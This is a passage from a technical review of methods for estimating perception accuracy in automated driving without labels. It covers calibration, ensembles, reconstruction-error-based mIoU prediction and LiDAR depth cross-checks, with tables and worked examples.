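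Calibrated confidence would already be a form of performance prediction, because its average over many pixels would equal the share that are correct. In the example the average confidence is 80.5% and the true accuracy is 69%, so the prediction is 11.5 points too high. The ECE is the largest such error possible on the data used to compute it. (The average confidence predicts pixel accuracy, however, not mIoU.)

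A low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence. A network that assigned 69% confidence to every pixel in the example would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help separate right pixels from wrong ones.

In object detection, ECE can also be low when a detector misses many objects, since missed objects have no confidence scores. When Mahin and colleagues compared YOLO11m's performance on clear days and at night, its ECE was slightly better at night (1.4 points instead of 2.1), even though its overall accuracy fell by more than half. A fixed confidence threshold does not solve this either. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found that a threshold set on clear days to keep missed objects to at most 20% let 28% to 36% go undetected at night.

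Other detectors became less well calibrated. DETR's ECE rose from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 20 to 28 in rain. Most of DETR's error was already present in clear weather, so night conditions can account for only about 14 of the 58 points.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the T that maximises the likelihood of the correct classes in a labelled validation set. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the segmentation does not change.

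At a temperature of T = 2, the confidence in the wrong answer in fog falls from 97.6% to 82.1%, and the confidence in the correct answer in clear weather falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. In this example, the wrong answer has the higher confidence at every temperature.

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the average overconfidence on clean images. If a network is 95% confident and 92% accurate on those images, a mild correction is enough. If fog then lowers its accuracy to 60% but its confidence only to 85%, the same correction removes little of the gap. In *Query2Uncertainty*, a paper on 3D object detection, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of standard corrections to the assumption that new data resemble the data used to fit the correction.

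A single temperature also moves every confidence in the same direction. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) observe in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that difficult conditions can cause both overconfident errors and underconfident correct answers. Overconfident errors can create hazards, and underconfidence can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily. Lowering every confidence to reduce the overconfidence makes the underconfidence worse.

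Temperature scaling can even raise a network's confidence in its wrong answers. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. This happened in all four settings tested, because the fitted temperatures were below 1. The result comes from medical imaging, but the same arithmetic applies to a segmentation network used in driving.

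### How much the correction helps on distorted images

Results on driving images are less discouraging than the theory might suggest. Kirscher and colleagues trained five networks on Cityscapes and fitted the corrections on 50 clean images. They then tested them on other Cityscapes images, both clean and with artificial noise, blur, brightness changes, compression or haze. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

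| Method | Clean | Mild distortion | Strong distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 6.3 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Average of five networks | 4.4 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Average of five, with temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Even under strong distortion, temperature scaling reduced the error from 8.7 to 6.2 points. But the remaining error was more than five times the 1.1 points measured on clean images, so a developer who tested only on clean images would have trusted the network's confidence far too much.

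The remaining error is larger in real bad weather. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation networks adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night scenes using unlabelled images of those conditions. For one of them, DAFormer, the ECE was 22.8 points without correction and 20.2 with a temperature fitted on clear images. Li and colleagues weight the classes equally, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the correction removed only 2.6 of the 22.8 points.

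The paper's own method uses a small additional network, trained partly on unlabelled bad-weather images, to choose a temperature for each pixel. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 12.2 points, about the same as for a network trained on labelled bad-weather images. The developer must still collect images of the relevant weather beforehand.

Beemelmanns and colleagues instead adjust the temperature for each detected object. They record the network's internal features for correctly detected training objects and estimate how common such features are. If a new object's features are unusual, the system changes that object's temperature within a fixed range. They report better calibration than standard corrections on normal and shifted data, for camera and LiDAR. However, like other checks for unusual input, the method could miss the foggy coat if its features resemble those seen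 in training.

### Running the network several times

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles obtain several answers for the same image and measure how much they differ.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during operation and runs the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the resulting probabilities is the prediction, and their spread shows how much the answer depends on which units were active.

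A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks, often five, which differ in their random starting values, their design or the way their training images were altered. Each network processes the image once. Again, the average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures disagreement.

The spread adds information that a single probability lacks. If five networks put the probability that an image contains a person at 90%, 20%, 70%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 30 points. The networks have learned different things about such images, and more training data might reduce the spread. If all five give 50%, the mean is the same but the spread is zero, and every output marks the image as ambiguous. The spread is also zero if all five give 2%, whether the image contains no person or all five networks have missed one.

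Both techniques multiply the computation. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, five in sequence take 100 milliseconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres in that time. Twenty dropout runs take 400 milliseconds, or more than 14 metres. Running the networks in parallel avoids the delay but requires several times the processing hardware. Dropout requires only one stored network, and its runs can share any layers before the first dropout step.

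Ensembles have better support than Monte Carlo dropout. On ACDC, Li and colleagues found that an ensemble reduced DAFormer's ECE from 22.8 to 17.7 points, twice the improvement that temperature scaling gave. They tested Monte Carlo dropout on a different shift, from computer-game images to real streets. There, dropout reduced the ECE from 12.6 to 10.4 points, and an ensemble reduced it to 9.1.

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues obtained much larger gains in an earlier study, *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*. They tested a Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K, whose images include rain, snow and night, and the ECE rose from 1.5 to 9.6 points. An ensemble of five networks reduced it to 1.1. However, the five had also trained on images with altered colours or styles, and one such network alone reached 3.7. Much of the improvement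 therefore came from the change in training, and the rest came from the ensemble.

Neither technique measures error directly. Networks trained on the same images can miss the same things, and if mud hides a cyclist, it hides the cyclist from every copy. Agreement between the copies is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Stop signs in a simulator

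Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such an ensemble in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Five detectors, two from the YOLO family and three from the DETR family, each gave a probability for the sign. The researchers set probabilities below 20% to zero and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five values at each distance.

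To pass, the mean had to reach 75% before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. The stopping distance in metres is

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. For a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt this gives about 26 metres, and the study used 25.55.

The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, making 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 harsher ones. In many scenarios that went well, the mean rose steadily and the spread narrowed as the car approached, but others failed. Of the weather settings, fog and low light had the greatest effect.

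| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passes 75% and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0% | about 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0% | about 12.5 m |
| Rain by day, same ambulance | 5% | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree partly hides the sign | 70% | about 8 m |

The ambulance caused most of the delay in the first three scenes; rain and darkness together added only another metre or two. But the confidence followed a different course in the rain at night. Its mean climbed to 68% at 16.5 metres, fell to 55% at 13.5 metres, and only then passed 75%. In the scene with the tree, the mean passed 75% at 19.5 metres, then dropped well below that and fluctuated until the car was about 8 metres from the sign.

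Such a drop matters because the braking decision may depend on the confidence. A system that starts to brake at 75% and releases the brake below that level would lose braking distance it cannot recover. At 48 km/h a car covers 13.4 metres in a one-second reaction time, so if it first accepts the sign from 12.5 metres away, it passes the sign before it begins to brake.

Two runs with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign, produced similar patterns. At 10 mph the mean stayed above 75% from about 28 to 12 metres, fell from 85% to 15% at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Software that tracks objects over time could compensate for this drop by using the earlier detections. It could not have helped at 25 mph, where the mean was about zero all the way to the stopping distance of 19 metres. The spread was also close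 to zero because all five detectors missed the sign, so an alarm triggered by disagreement between them would not have gone off.

These results show ways the detectors can fail but do not measure how often they do. The researchers selected the cases, and the simulated scenarios do not reflect how common each combination is on real roads. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera has no motion blur. One scene meant to show severe glare places the sun ten degrees below the horizon. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, with no special training for driving, so a production system might do better.

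The pass mark is strict because if one of the five detectors reports nothing, the other four must average 94% to reach a mean of 75%. But it is lenient in rain, because the study kept the stopping distance for a dry road. The study's formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt, so some scenarios that passed in rain might have failed at that distance.

### What confidence scores do well

Confidence scores are still worth keeping despite these failures. They need no additional computation or sensor, and they apply to individual objects. If the lorry ahead has a confidence of 40%, the planning software can treat that detection as doubtful, whereas a warning that the whole frame is poor does not show whether the doubt applies to the lorry or to the sign beside the road.

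Confidence can also rank predictions well even when its values are wrong. If every value is 20 points too high, the least confident predictions are still the ones to check first. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases its correction on the assumption that most data shifts roughly preserve this order. Cygert and colleagues provide some support for this. By keeping only the most confident predictions, they could label 56.5% of pixels at 95% precision with one network and 71.2% with the ensemble.

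The foggy coat shows that the order is not always preserved. Even a perfect ranking would show only which pixels are most likely to be wrong, not whether 5% or 40% of all pixels are wrong. To predict accuracy, the vehicle must also translate the pattern of confidence into an expected score.

### Letting a second model read the probabilities

Matthias Rottmann and colleagues developed such a step for segmentation. Their method estimates the quality of each segment, meaning a connected group of pixels with the same predicted class. It starts from the dispersion of the softmax probabilities, or how widely they are distributed over the classes. One measure is the entropy, scaled here to run from 0 to 1 for C classes:

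entropy = −(1 / ln C) × sum over all classes of p × ln p

A pixel with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% has an entropy of 0.86, while the foggy coat, at 97.6%, has only 0.12. Another measure is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 10 points for the first pixel and almost 96 for the coat.

The method averages these measures separately over each segment's interior and edge, and adds features such as the segment's size. A small second model learns from labelled images how these quantities relate to the segment's intersection over union with the ground truth. It can then estimate that score on the road without labels.

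The second model helps because the same entropy can mean different things. High values along the edge of a car are normal, since the boundary is hard to place. The same values throughout a small isolated patch labelled "person" suggest that the patch may not be a person. A fixed threshold on average entropy could treat the two alike, but a model trained on many labelled segments can learn the difference.

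Taylor and colleagues apply a similar idea to object detection. Their second model consists of decision trees fitted on 21,831 labelled driving images. For each box it reads the detector's class probabilities, their entropy and the gap between the top two, along with the size of the box and how crowded its surroundings are. It then estimates the probability that the box contains a real object. (Later monitors trained on network outputs extend this approach.)

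Both methods still depend on the first network's output, so neither can rate a pedestrian that the network missed, because there is no segment or box to rate. The relationship that the second model learned can also change in weather absent from its training images, as can the best calibration temperature. If distortion makes the first network wrong while its probabilities still look normal, evidence of the error has to come from elsewhere, such as the image itself or another sensor.

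## Predicting segmentation accuracy from how well the image can be reconstructed

A vehicle on the road has no correct segmentation to compare its output with, but it has the camera image. If a network compresses that image and rebuilds it, the vehicle can measure the difference between the two versions without labels. This difference is useful for predicting segmentation accuracy if the images the network rebuilds badly are also the ones it segments badly.

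### A separate network that rebuilds the image

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues tested this idea in the 2020 paper *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder reduces the image to a much smaller set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Their encoder keeps one number for every 96 in the original, so the decoder has to fill in most of the detail from what it learned about street scenes in training. The autoencoder trains on the same images as the segmentation network, so its reconstructions should get worse on images of a different kind.

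The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error)

where the mean squared error is the average squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original. An error of 0.001 gives 30 dB and an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB, so every tenfold increase in error costs 10 dB. On the camera's scale of 0 to 255, 30 dB means that a typical value is off by about 8 steps, and 20 dB means about 25.

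One odd image is weak evidence about the surroundings, so Löhdefink and colleagues compare batches of images. Before release, they store a histogram of the PSNR values on the training images. During operation, the system collects a second histogram from new images and calculates the earth mover's distance between the two, which Löhdefink and colleagues call the domain mismatch. If each histogram is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Suppose half of the training images had a PSNR of 30 dB and half had 28 dB, and all the new images have 21 dB. Half of the earth then moves 9 dB and half moves 7 dB, so the distance is 8 dB.

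They trained both networks on Cityscapes and tested them on BDD100K and on KITTI, a driving dataset from one German city and its surroundings.

| Test images | Mean PSNR | Domain mismatch | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 dB | 0 dB | 81.2% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 dB | 1.31 dB | 66.7% |
| BDD100K, training | 21.01 dB | 8.53 dB | 23.1% |
| BDD100K, validation | 21.26 dB | 8.29 dB | 26.7% |
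| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 9.41 dB | 51.1% |

The proposed alarm threshold is twice the mismatch of the validation images, here 2.62 dB. Both foreign datasets exceed it by a wide margin, and the segmentation network performs much worse on both. The method therefore detects the change of domain in this test.

The vehicle cannot work out from the mismatch how much accuracy it has lost. KITTI has the largest mismatch, yet the network scores about twice as high on KITTI as on BDD100K. When Löhdefink and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K instead, it lost 9.9 mIoU points on Cityscapes, where the mismatch was 0.74 dB, and 9.7 points on KITTI, where the mismatch was 3.77 dB. They recognise this limit and rely on the ranking only below the threshold.

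The histograms also seem to add little. In all eight comparisons between datasets, the earth mover's distance equals the difference in mean PSNR to within 0.01 dB, so a system could have stored only the mean PSNR and raised the same alarms. Either version needs a batch of images, so the vehicle gets no estimate for a single frame, such as the one in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

### Attaching a decoder to the segmentation network

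In 2022 Bär and colleagues dropped the separate autoencoder. A segmentation network already has an encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a map of classes. They add a second decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the same features. The method has five steps:

1. Train the segmentation network on labelled images as usual, then freeze it, so that none of its parameters can change.
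2. Attach the reconstruction decoder to the frozen encoder. Train only this decoder, on the same images, to make the mean squared error as small as possible.
3. Take some labelled images that were not part of the training, make distorted copies, and run all of them through the network. Record the mIoU and the PSNR of each one.
4. Fit a curve that gives mIoU as a function of PSNR.
5. On the road, calculate the PSNR of the current image and read the predicted mIoU off the curve.

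Freezing the segmentation network leaves its output unchanged, so a manufacturer can add the decoder to a network it has already tested. When Bär and colleagues trained both tasks together instead, segmentation got worse in their preliminary experiments.

The curve is a second-order polynomial:

predicted mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁ × PSNR + θ₂ × PSNR²

A least-squares fit on the labelled images determines the three coefficients. For illustration, suppose they are θ₀ = −10, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.05, with mIoU in per cent. An image with a reconstruction error of 0.001 has a PSNR of 30 dB, so its predicted mIoU is −10 + 15 + 45 = 50%. If spray raises the error to 0.01, the PSNR falls to 20 dB and the prediction to −10 + 10 + 20 = 20%. The vehicle can make both calculations without labels, which were needed only in step 4.

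This method depends on the hypothesis that segmentation and reconstruction deteriorate together because they draw on the same features. That is plausible, but the two tasks need different information from those features. For example, the network needs a car's colour to rebuild the image but not to label the car. A decoder might therefore poorly reconstruct a street that the network has segmented well, or the reverse. Whether this happens often enough to matter has to be tested empirically.

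### Tests with noise and attacks

Bär and colleagues used SwiftNet18, a compact network with 11.8 million parameters. According to *In Defense of Pre-trained ImageNet Architectures for Real-time Semantic Segmentation* (2019), which introduced the design, SwiftNet's small decoder relies on lateral connections. These carry fine detail directly from the early layers of the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the compressed features in between.

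They trained the network on 2,975 Cityscapes images, fitted the curve on 59 images from the town of Lindau and tested it on 441 images from Frankfurt and Münster. They also used 50 KITTI images for validation and 150 for testing, with no further training. Every image appears in 49 versions, one clean and 48 distorted by Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, or the attacks FGSM and PGD, each at 12 strengths from 0.25/255 to 32/255. The 2,891 pairs of PSNR and mIoU from Lindau therefore cover only 59 different street scenes.

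They first checked the Pearson correlation between PSNR and mIoU, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. These are the results on the validation images for the decoder they chose:

| Input | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.01 | −0.42 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FGSM attack | 0.88 | 0.79 |
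| PGD attack | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All conditions together | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Without the lateral connections, the overall correlation on Cityscapes fell to 0.76, although on clean images it was slightly better, at 0.19. A decoder that mirrors the encoder also reached 0.85 with lateral connections, but it has about 11.2 million parameters. Bär and colleagues therefore preferred the SwiftNet version, whose 0.95 million parameters make the whole network only about 8% larger.

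On the Cityscapes test images, the correlation was 0.90, and the predicted mIoU was off by 10.12 points on average. This was better than an earlier method based on depth and LiDAR, but the earlier method did better on KITTI.

An average error of 10 points is large for a safety function. If the vehicle predicts 50%, the true value could easily be 40% or 60%, and the root mean square error of 13.18 points means some predictions were much further off. Neither figure separates overestimates, which are the dangerous errors, from underestimates.

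Some of the error probably comes from the choice of calibration images. On clean images from Lindau, the average PSNR was 29.9 dB and the average mIoU per image was 49.4%. In Frankfurt and Münster, the PSNR was almost the same, 29.4 dB, but the mIoU was 61.4%. A curve fitted in Lindau would therefore tend to underestimate the mIoU by about 12 points on clean images from the other two cities. This error is on the cautious side, but a curve fitted in Frankfurt would overestimate the mIoU for a car driving in Lindau.

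The effect is similar on KITTI. The average error on the KITTI test images was 11.62 points with the curve from Lindau and 8.00 with a curve fitted on 50 labelled KITTI images. A manufacturer might therefore need labelled images from each new region, or for each new camera, even though the decoder needs none.

### Why the correlation mostly reflects distortion strength

Bär and colleagues found that PSNR mostly cannot separate frames that the network handles well from frames it handles badly, despite its overall correlation of 0.85 with mIoU. Among images with the same strength of distortion, for instance FGSM at 2/255 or at 12/255, the correlation was low. They conclude that the overall correlation is high only because stronger distortion lowers both PSNR and mIoU.

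Eight invented images show how this can happen.

| | PSNR | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 29 dB | 40% |
| Clean image 2 | 29 dB | 60% |
| Clean image 3 | 31 dB | 40% |
| Clean image 4 | 31 dB | 60% |
| Noisy image 1 | 19 dB | 10% |
| Noisy image 2 | 19 dB | 30% |
| Noisy image 3 | 21 dB | 10% |
| Noisy image 4 | 21 dB | 30% |

The correlation is exactly zero within the clean images and within the noisy ones, but 0.82 across all eight. The best-fitting curve predicts a lower mIoU for the noisy group, but its predictions don't separate good frames from bad within either group, so they are off by 10 points on average.

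The definition of PSNR suggests why distortion strength matters most. No clean image is available on the road, so the method compares the reconstruction with the distorted input. The decoder has only learned to rebuild clean images. If it produces something close to the clean scene and reproduces none of the added noise, all of that noise counts as reconstruction error. Since distortion strength ε is the root mean square change per pixel value, the distortion then adds about ε² to the mean squared error, whatever its type. If the error starts at 0.001, a distortion of strength 16/255 raises it to 0.0049, and PSNR falls from 30 dB to 23 dB.

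Real decoders will not behave quite so neatly, but the calculation fits two of the findings. The first is that PSNR depended almost entirely on distortion strength, while mIoU also depended on distortion type. The second is that lateral connections helped. They raised the larger decoder's PSNR on clean images from 21.5 dB to 31.8 dB, and the better a decoder rebuilds clean images, the more a distortion lowers its PSNR. By the same calculation, a distortion of 16/255 would lower PSNR by only about 2 dB without lateral connections, because the reconstruction was already poor, and by more than 8 dB with them.

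Images with equal PSNR can still differ in segmentation accuracy. PSNR measures the size of the errors in pixel values, but segmentation also depends on where the values change and in which direction, which attacks such as PGD exploit. Suppose that at 20 dB a network reaches 30% accuracy under random noise but only 10% under an attack (again invented figures). A curve fitted on both would predict something like 20%, which is too low for the noise and too high for the attack. The vehicle cannot correct for this unless it can also identify the type of distortion.

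The test was also favourable to the method because the images used to fit the curve contained the same four distortions, at the same strengths, as the test images. Bär and colleagues did not report how the method performs on kinds of distortion missing from the calibration.

### Can a high PSNR simply count as good?

Bär and colleagues do not think the missing correlation on clean images is a practical problem. They suggest setting a PSNR threshold and discarding the exact prediction for any image above it. For those images, the vehicle would assume that its perception is good, because a high PSNR goes with a high mIoU on average.

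This is reasonable for a distortion alarm. If PSNR drops from 30 to 20 dB between one junction and the next, something has happened to the image, and the vehicle should probably react immediately, even if it is unclear whether its mIoU is 15% or 25%.

Reconstruction quality has serious limits as a way of finding perception errors. The prediction errors vary widely around their average, and Bär and colleagues note that they were visibly larger where the network performed well. A perception error unrelated to distortion, such as missing a pedestrian in a dark coat, can also occur in an image that is easy to reconstruct, and the vehicle would then count the frame as good.

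The threshold would also have to suit the camera. Clean KITTI images averaged only 20.3 dB, roughly 10 dB below clean Cityscapes images, so most of them would fall below a threshold chosen for Cityscapes. Below the threshold, the vehicle would use the curve, which would mislead it about which frames to trust because the correlation between PSNR and mIoU on clean KITTI images was −0.42, meaning that frames with higher PSNR tended to have lower mIoU. The low PSNR on KITTI does correctly indicate that the network performs worse there than on Cityscapes, but PSNR fails to rank the individual KITTI frames correctly.

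### Improving the decoder

Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023), in *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, tried three changes to the design.

The first is initialisation. The reconstruction decoder can start training from random values or from a copy of the trained segmentation decoder. The second is parameter sharing, in which the two decoders have some layers in common before they separate. The third adds lateral connections between the decoders, so that the reconstruction decoder receives features from the segmentation decoder as well as from the encoder. Parameter sharing and lateral connections both tie the reconstruction more closely to the computation that produces the segmentation. In the 2022 design, the reconstruction could not reflect errors that arose after the encoder.

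They also combined three decoder designs with four encoders, going beyond SwiftNet18. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are older convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. ConvNeXt-T is a modernised convolutional network, and Swin-T is a transformer, which relates different parts of the image to each other. For each combination, the table gives the setup with the lowest prediction error listed on Bär and colleagues' code page. The correlation is for Cityscapes, and the errors are in mIoU points.

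| Segmentation network | mIoU on clean Cityscapes images | Correlation | Mean error, Cityscapes | Mean error, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftNet with ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 0.86 | 7.45 | 7.12 |
| SwiftNet with ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 0.89 | 6.93 | 6.25 |
| SwiftNet with Swin-T | 69.0% | 0.70 | 11.96 | 9.59 |
| SwiftNet with ConvNeXt-T | 74.8% | 0.68 | 12.56 | 9.15 |
| Monodepth2 with ResNet-18 | 60.5% | 0.83 | 7.63 | 7.09 |
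| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 0.81 | 9.54 | 7.84 |
| DeepLabV3+ with Swin-T | 64.7% | 0.81 | 10.53 | 9.41 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ConvNeXt-T | 69.0% | 0.62 | 13.09 | 12.12 |

These results are from the validation data, which for Cityscapes are the 59 images from Lindau, so the 7.45 points for ResNet-18 are not comparable with the 10.12 points on the 2022 test images. However, Bär and colleagues report that their best setup beat all earlier image-only methods on both datasets.

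No single combination was best in every case. Links between the decoders appear in seven of the eight best setups, and shared layers in six. Starting from the segmentation decoder's values helped least often, since six of the eight started from random values.

More troubling, a more accurate encoder can make the predictions worse. With SwiftNet, replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T raised the segmentation accuracy by almost 10 points but nearly doubled the prediction error. With DeepLabV3+, ConvNeXt-T again gave the most accurate segmentation and the worst predictions. A stronger encoder may discard more of the detail that reconstruction needs, or its accuracy may hold up better under mild noise, so that PSNR falls while mIoU does not. The published figures do not show whether either explanation is right. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer would have to measure the prediction error again after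 each upgrade of its perception network, because the method might no longer work.

### Why the best correlation can give a worse prediction

The 2022 experiments used correlation to choose between decoder designs. Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt found that this can select the wrong design, because the setup with the highest correlation does not always have the lowest prediction error. Their results show the same mismatch between networks. With a ResNet-18 encoder on KITTI, the SwiftNet version had a higher correlation than the Monodepth2 version (0.78 versus 0.72) but also a higher root mean square error (9.03 versus 8.73 points).

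Correlation has no units. It describes how tightly the points cluster around a line compared with how widely they are spread overall. For a straight-line fit with correlation ρ,

root mean square error = (standard deviation of mIoU) × √(1 − ρ²)

If one network's mIoU values have a standard deviation of 20 points and ρ is 0.86, the prediction error is 10.2 points. If another network's values have a standard deviation of 18 points and ρ is 0.83, the error is 10.0 points. The prediction error is smaller for the second network, despite the lower correlation, because its mIoU varies less.

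A constant offset also doesn't affect correlation, which would be the same even if every prediction were 15 points too high. The 2022 results on KITTI are a mild example, with a correlation of 0.73 for both calibrations but an average error of 11.62 points for one and 8.00 for the other. A developer using the estimate for safety decisions should therefore compare designs by their prediction errors, and preferably by how often they overestimate accuracy.

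### Fog, glare and dirt

Noise and attacks add detail that the decoder has trouble reconstructing, while bad weather often removes detail from the image. *ICM* (2026), a paper on adapting segmentation networks to bad weather, describes how such weather reduces texture, alters the illumination and makes similar classes harder to tell apart. An image with little texture can be easier to reconstruct than a clear one.

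If fog halves the contrast of an image and the decoder's errors shrink in proportion, the mean squared error falls to a quarter and PSNR *rises* by 6 dB. With the invented coefficients from above, the predicted mIoU of an image that had 24 dB in clear air would rise from about 31% to 50%, while the true mIoU would fall. Glare could have a similar effect, since a patch of pure white is very easy to reconstruct. Whether real decoders behave like this depends on how much the unfamiliar look of a foggy or sunlit scene increases their errors, which lowers PSNR.

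The most direct evidence comes from *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023). They attached a very similar reconstruction decoder to a frozen DeepLabV3+ network. Their data came from Synthia, a set of computer-generated street scenes that includes fog, rain, night and winter. They trained on 2,392 dawn images, then tested on 1,775 other dawn images and 13,921 images of other seasons, weather and times of day.

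The unfamiliar conditions lowered PSNR overall. Most dawn images had 18 to 22 dB and most of the others 13 to 20 dB. Performance prediction requires mIoU to rise with PSNR, but among the dawn images it hardly did. Among the others, mIoU fell as PSNR rose, so the images that the decoder rebuilt best were, on average, segmented worst. Sämann and Gross conclude that mIoU cannot be deduced from PSNR alone.

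This is the closest published test to the conditions a vehicle will meet, and its results count against the method. A curve that rises with PSNR, as in the noise experiments, would have ranked the foggy and dark images in the wrong order. This does not refute the results of Bär and colleagues, who used a different network, real photographs and a different kind of distortion. Synthia's weather is also simulated.

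Sämann and Gross therefore use PSNR only to detect whether the vehicle has left the conditions of its training data. Single images were not enough because the two groups overlapped between 18 and 20 dB, but averaging PSNR over 50 consecutive images separated them completely. At Synthia's five images per second this takes ten seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the time, but consecutive frames at 30 per second look almost the same, so averaging 50 of them would probably smooth out less of the variation. Averaging can also dilute a short disturbance. If sun glare lowers PSNR from 20 to 13 dB for two of the ten seconds, the average falls only to 18.6 dB.

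Dirt on the lens can even raise PSNR slightly. Suppose that mud covers 2% of the picture, hides a cyclist, and forms a smooth brown patch that the decoder rebuilds perfectly. If the error elsewhere stays at 0.001, the PSNR rises from 30.0 to 30.1 dB, and the predicted mIoU would rise slightly too. A per-pixel map of the reconstruction error would not help, since the muddy patch would look like the most reliable part of the image.

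For some decisions, recognising the conditions may be enough. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a system that identifies the conditions in an image and passes the image to a network trained for them. On two sets of real night images, a network trained on Cityscapes reached an mIoU of 11.5% and 19.2%. The system recognised every image as adverse and sent it to a network trained on ACDC, which reached 50.6% and 55.8%. Switching networks helps a vehicle far more than only knowing that its mIoU is about 11%, but the vehicle still does not know which night frames the second network gets wrong.

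### Where reconstruction has gone since

Later work has mostly kept the decoder but dropped the accuracy estimate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) applied the idea to networks that estimate distance from a single camera image. They too freeze the trained network and train a second decoder to reconstruct the input from its features, but they use the reconstruction error only to flag images unlike the training data. They report that this method detected such images better than existing uncertainty methods, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

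Their tests used KITTI as the familiar data, and Indian roads, computer-generated streets and indoor scenes such as bathrooms as the unfamiliar data. Bathrooms are easy to detect as unfamiliar because they look so different from roads. The researchers also mention a known weakness of autoencoders: they often reconstruct unfamiliar images well, so the error stays low and the system gives no warning.

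*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) also estimates performance without ground truth, but for lane detection. It mainly addresses the case where a manufacturer takes a lane detector to a new environment, where collecting and labelling new images is expensive. An estimate for this purpose can average over many images, so it can tolerate single-frame errors that would be unacceptable in a moving vehicle.

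Testing the 2022 and 2023 decoders directly on images of real bad weather would not be hard. The test would need only PSNR, which can be computed for any image, and labels for checking the predictions, which ACDC provides. Researchers could fit the curve on artificial noise, as Bär and colleagues did, then apply it to the ACDC images and count how often it overestimates mIoU in each kind of weather.

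## Checking perception against depth measurements and other sensors

The reconstruction method compares the camera image only with a copy of itself, whereas a second sensor provides a reference that does not come from the image. LiDAR measures distance, so it can show whether a network has judged distances correctly, but it cannot supply the missing class labels. If the network's distances and classes tend to go wrong together, the distance error also gives some indication of how accurate the classes are.

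### Distance as a stand-in for class

*Online Performance Prediction of Perception DNNs by Multi-Task Learning With Depth Estimation* (Klingner and Fingscheidt, 2021) builds on this idea to predict mIoU. Its network has one encoder and two decoders. From a single camera image, one decoder assigns a class to every pixel and the other assigns a distance. During driving, the vehicle compares the estimated distances with LiDAR measurements of the same scene. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues, 2021) refined the training.

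The depth decoder learns from unlabelled video. A helper network estimates how the camera moved between two frames. The estimated movement and distances determine what the neighbouring frame should look like from the current position, and the difference from the real image is the training error. Video from one camera is not enough to determine absolute scale, because a street and a half-size model of it can produce the same pictures. Klingner and colleagues therefore multiply all distances by a constant factor obtained from validation images with known distances.

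The measure of depth accuracy is the share of LiDAR-measured pixels for which

max(estimated distance / measured distance, measured distance / estimated distance) < 1.25

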